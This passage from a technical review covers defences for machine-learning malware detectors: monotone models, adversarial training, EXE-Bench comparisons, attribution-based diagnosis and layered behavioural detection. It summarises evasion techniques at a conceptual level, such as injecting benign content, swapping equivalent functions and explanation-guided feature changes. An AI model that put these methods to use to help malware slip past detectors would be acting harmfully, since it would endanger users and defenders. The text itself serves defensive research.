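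Early attempts failed for a similar reason. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed forbidding negative weights in neural networks, including malware detectors. In later studies, malware with appended content still evaded a version of MalConv with this restriction. *Mal2GCN* (2021) attributes this to MalConv's embedding layer. Adding bytes doesn't necessarily raise the numbers this layer produces, so non-negative weights in the later layers don't make the whole network monotone.

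#### What monotonicity costs

Suppose a genuine installer has A, B and D. The original detector scores it 4 and doesn't flag it, but the monotone one scores it 6 and raises a false alarm. More generally, a monotone detector can't flag a malicious program without also flagging every benign program that has all the same features.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) measured how often this conflict arises in Android apps. When the detector used a list of 10,000 features, the conflict affected 32% of malware. The share fell to 14% with 100,000 features, and to 3% when the detector could use any feature it encountered. Describing each app with more features reduces the conflict because fewer benign apps match a malicious one in every respect.

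The table compares ordinary detectors with monotone versions. For Windows, accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. For Android, it is the F1 score. The Windows evasion rate is the share of malware that got past the detector with at least one of eight attacks. The Android rate comes from a white-box attack that adds code from benign apps.

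| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows trees, 40 hand-picked features | 92.3% | 76.2% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Windows trees, EMBER features | 97.5% | 92.7% | 25.0% | 26.5% |
| Android linear model | 0.31 | 0.24 | 100% | 0% |
| Android trees | 0.38 | 0.24 | 100% | 0% |
| Android neural network | 0.38 | 0.13 | 100% | 0% |
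| MalSets (Android) | 0.48 | 0.38 | 96.5% | 0% |

With EMBER features, which attackers can reduce, the monotone trees were less accurate than the ordinary trees and no harder to evade. Gimenez and colleagues also hand-picked features that attackers can't easily reduce. With those, no malicious files evaded the monotone trees, but only two of 200 evaded the ordinary trees. Catching two more files doesn't justify losing 16 points of accuracy unless the defender needs a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has tried.

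The benefit is much larger for Android. Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. The F1 scores are low even for ordinary detectors, partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious and the apps changed over the years.

Their own design, MalSets, lost the smallest share of its accuracy, about 20%. A text model turns the name of each feature into numbers, which lets the detector handle features it never saw in training. A small network converts these numbers into 200 measurements, and MalSets keeps the highest value of each measurement across the app. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it. The score is a weighted sum of these maximums, with no negative weights. Only this last step needs a restriction, which Herzog and colleagues think is partly why MalSets loses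 less accuracy than other monotone detectors. MalSets had a higher F1 score than ten of the twelve existing detectors they tested, most of which an attacker could evade almost at will.

#### Attackers who remove features

None of these guarantees covers an attacker who removes a suspicious feature. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) notes that deleting content from a malicious PDF often takes little effort, and trains its detectors to resist deletions as well as insertions.

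Gimenez and colleagues deal with one kind of removal, in which the attacker replaces something with an equivalent. Suppose a program can use function P or function Q for the same task. Replacing P with Q lowers one count and raises the other, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use the sum. Their system, ERDALT, learns such combinations from malware before and after known attacks. If $\delta$ is the change an attack makes to the feature list, ERDALT looks for a linear transformation $L$ with

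$$L\delta \ge 0$$

for every known $\delta$. Because $L$ is linear, this also holds for any sequence of known changes. On EMBER features, ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96% of the malware, compared with 87.4% and 71.5% for a monotone network without the transformation. In practice, its protection is only as good as its list of known changes.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also uses known attacks, but without requiring a particular kind of model. Developers alter malicious files as an attacker would, label the results malicious and add them to the training data. Al-Dujaili, Huang and Hemberg (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, applied an early version to Windows programs. The method treats training as a contest:

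$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the detector's weights, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ measures the detector's error, and $S(x)$ is the set of altered versions of $x$ that still work. The inner step finds the altered version that gives the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

The weakness is that $S(x)$ contains only the changes the developers thought of. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compares several defences and recommends adversarial training, but warns that it works best against the attacks used in training and may not protect against new ones.

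Defences for Windows detectors have worked well against familiar types of attack. Gimenez and colleagues trained each of their defences on 1,033 altered files. After adversarial training, about 95% of attacks on tree ensembles with EMBER features failed, and accuracy didn't drop. They don't report testing on a type of attack left out of training, so the 95% probably doesn't apply to new types of attack.

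In *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Imran, Appice and Malerba (2024) trained tree ensembles against five types of attack, one at a time. The clearest gain was against an attack that adds content from benign programs. Training cut the number of altered files the trees missed from 75 to 2 out of 6,857, while false alarms rose from 62 to 69 among 13,494 benign files. The number of misses hardly changed for three of the other attacks.

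The ordinary trees had already caught 98.9% of those 6,857 files, which left little to improve. The altered files seem to be ones that had fooled MalConv, so many of them may never have been a serious threat to the trees. A harder test would let the attacker design new files to evade the retrained trees.

Herzog and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Android. Their attacker altered every malicious app each month to fool the current detector, and analysts labelled the 400 apps the detector classified with the least confidence. Training on those labels cut the evasion rate of the unrestricted version of MalSets from about 97% to 25%. Training on them did not help the older linear model, which the attacker still evaded every time.

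The unrestricted version's F1 score fell from 0.48 without attacks to 0.37 with them. It fell further, to 0.30, when the attacker kept altering each app until the detector labelled it benign with high confidence, so that it wouldn't be sent to an analyst. The monotone version scored 0.38 in all three cases. It is therefore worth using if most malware authors try to evade the detector, but not if few do.

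Network detectors have the same difficulty with new attacks. In *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) criticise several adversarial training methods for relying on known attack patterns and needing resource-intensive retraining. They propose altering the traffic features that an attacker seems to be probing, so that the attacker draws wrong conclusions about the detector. This is closer to secrecy than to robustness because it works by misleading the attacker.

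### What EXE-Bench found

A robust detector also has to be accurate, keep up with new malware and run fast enough for an ordinary laptop. Ponte and colleagues compared 30 Windows detectors on all of these requirements in EXE-Bench. They scored each detector from 0 to 1 on accuracy for files from the training period, accuracy for later files, robustness and speed, then averaged these to get an overall score.

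To measure robustness, the researchers altered 5,000 malicious programs with attacks of increasing strength, from changing a few bytes to injecting several megabytes. They plotted the detection rate against the size of the change and took the area under the curve. They also tested each altered file on the detectors it hadn't been designed to fool.

| Detector | Accuracy | Later accuracy | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
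|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, voting on pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| BBDnn, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

BBDnn is a neural network that reads a file's first 100 kilobytes. The two variants in the table have certificates, mathematical guarantees that changes up to a certain size won't alter the verdict. One cuts the file into pieces and takes a majority vote across them. The other takes a vote across many copies of the file, each with different bytes randomly deleted.

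Both certified variants were less robust than the plain network. The strongest attacks injected far more content than the certificates cover. Content injected from benign programs can also fill many of the pieces and make the vote come out benign. Ponte and colleagues lacked the resources to design attacks against the certified detectors, so they used only files meant to fool other detectors. A direct attack would probably have evaded the certified detectors even more often.

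Random deletion was also slow. Its speed score corresponds to about 3 seconds per file, compared with 0.14 seconds for the EMBER trees. When Ponte and colleagues left speed out of the average, this variant rose from 22nd place to 4th. The overall ranking therefore depends heavily on speed making up a quarter of each detector's score. An organisation that checks files on powerful servers might reasonably rank the detectors differently.

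BBDnn's robustness may come partly from ignoring most of a large file. Content that an attacker adds beyond the part it reads doesn't change the score, but the detector would also miss a malicious component there.

EXE-Bench includes no adversarially trained detectors because of the computation required. Ponte and colleagues cite earlier work on networks that read raw bytes, in which the fastest method took 5.7 days to make three passes over fewer than 300,000 files. The EMBER trees trained in four minutes once the features were ready. The benchmark also doesn't include monotone detectors, and its attackers saw scores but no explanations. It shows that accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to robustness, but it doesn't measure how much harder a robust detector is to evade when the attacker knows its reasons.

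### How defenders can use attributions

Developers can use the same attributions to find weak features before an attacker does. They can check the features that rank highest in a global explanation and consider removing any that an attacker could easily change and that have little to do with malicious behaviour. This check would have flagged both the obsolete header that MalConv relied on and the default network setting in Mangiacapre and colleagues' experiment.

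Removing weak features need not reduce accuracy much. Gimenez and colleagues used examples of attacks to find these features, and kept only the EMBER features whose values no attack had lowered. For a random forest, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.2%, and the number of malicious files that evaded detection fell from 38 out of 200 to none. This method is simpler than ERDALT and had a better result. Gradient-boosted trees lost more accuracy, falling from 97.5% to 93.8%, but also ended with no evasions.

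The developer could use attributions to decide which of these features to examine first. The attributions would need to be recalculated after each round, because the retrained detector may rely on another feature that is just as easy to change. Since SHAP can divide credit among related features, the developer should check groups of related features as well as single ones.

#### Diagnosing a successful evasion

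After an attacker evades a detector, a developer can compare the attacker's changes with the detector's reasons for calling the altered file benign. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) did this for seven malware detectors and one image classifier. For malware, it used LIME to check whether each changed feature now counted towards "benign" or still towards "malicious". If an attacker changes ten features and seven now count towards "benign", the attack's precision on that file is 0.7.

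On average across the eight models, 45% of altered inputs had only a loose connection between the changes and the new verdict, and 36% of individual changes pushed in the wrong direction. The share of changes that pushed the wrong way was only 5% to 7% for two detectors with EMBER features, but 33% to 61% for five detectors of recorded program behaviour.

A developer could use this to find the few changes that caused an evasion and fix how the detector handles them. But LIME's explanations can be inaccurate or vary between runs, as Amich and Eshete acknowledge, so some of the changes that seemed useless may have mattered.

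The same analysis also improved the attack. When Amich and Eshete used explanations to choose which features to change, the accuracy of the attacked models fell by a further 13.4% on average. They used the same basic attack with and without explanations, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons. However, they altered only feature lists.

#### Flagging unusual explanations

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai proposed in 2019 that defenders could use SHAP values to detect inputs altered to fool a classifier. They trained a second model to distinguish the SHAP values of altered images from those of normal ones. The idea is that features may contribute to the classifier's output differently when an input has been altered, even if the output itself looks normal.

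The invented detector with the benign-looking feature D shows how this could work for malware. With an all-absent baseline, the altered program has attributions of +3 for A, +2 for B and −2 for D. Its score of 4 looks harmless, but a benign program seldom has so much evidence against it. A defender could flag any program whose baseline score plus positive attributions reaches the alert threshold. For this program, that sum is 6.

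For this detector, ignoring the negative attributions gives the same score as the monotone version, so it brings back the false alarm for the genuine installer with A, B and D. But the defender has more choice about what to do with the flagged program, such as sending it to an analyst instead of blocking it.

An attacker who knows about the check can try to evade both the check and the detector, perhaps by removing A instead of adding D. Chung and Han's attack suggests this may be possible for network traffic, since changing only a few features made the altered traffic look less unusual to an anomaly detector. A check on attributions needs testing against attackers who know it is there, because the attacks it was trained on may be much easier to spot than theirs.

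### Adding a detector that uses different evidence

An attacker can lower a static detector's score without changing the program's behaviour by adding content to the file that never runs. A second detector that monitors the program as it runs would be unaffected. Explanations of the static detector also reveal little about what the second one measures, unless a console shows explanations of both.

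How much it helps to use both detectors depends on whether they miss the same files. Suppose the static detector misses 35% of altered malware and the behavioural one misses 20%. If their failures are independent, only 7% gets past both. If everything that evades the behavioural detector also evades the static one, 20% still does. Using both can also raise more false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of benign files and an alert from either is enough to flag a file, the combined rate can approach 2%.

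Behavioural detectors aren't necessarily harder to evade on their own. In Amich and Eshete's experiments, adding harmless behaviours to the feature lists reduced the accuracy of five such detectors from 95% or 96% to between 6% and 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues mention their earlier attack, which disguised a program's recorded system calls without breaking the program. Some malware also behaves harmlessly while a detector is monitoring it. The second detector is useful because the attacker has to evade both detectors with the same program, and evading one may make it harder to evade the other. For example, the static detector may classify code that checks for monitoring as suspicious.

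Because running files is slow, an organisation may run only those that the static detector finds uncertain. Herzog and colleagues' more persistent attacker shows the risk of this arrangement, because a file never reaches the second detector if an attacker can lower its static score far enough. Also sending the second detector a random sample of low-scoring files would catch some of these files and show developers how often the static detector gives malware a low score.
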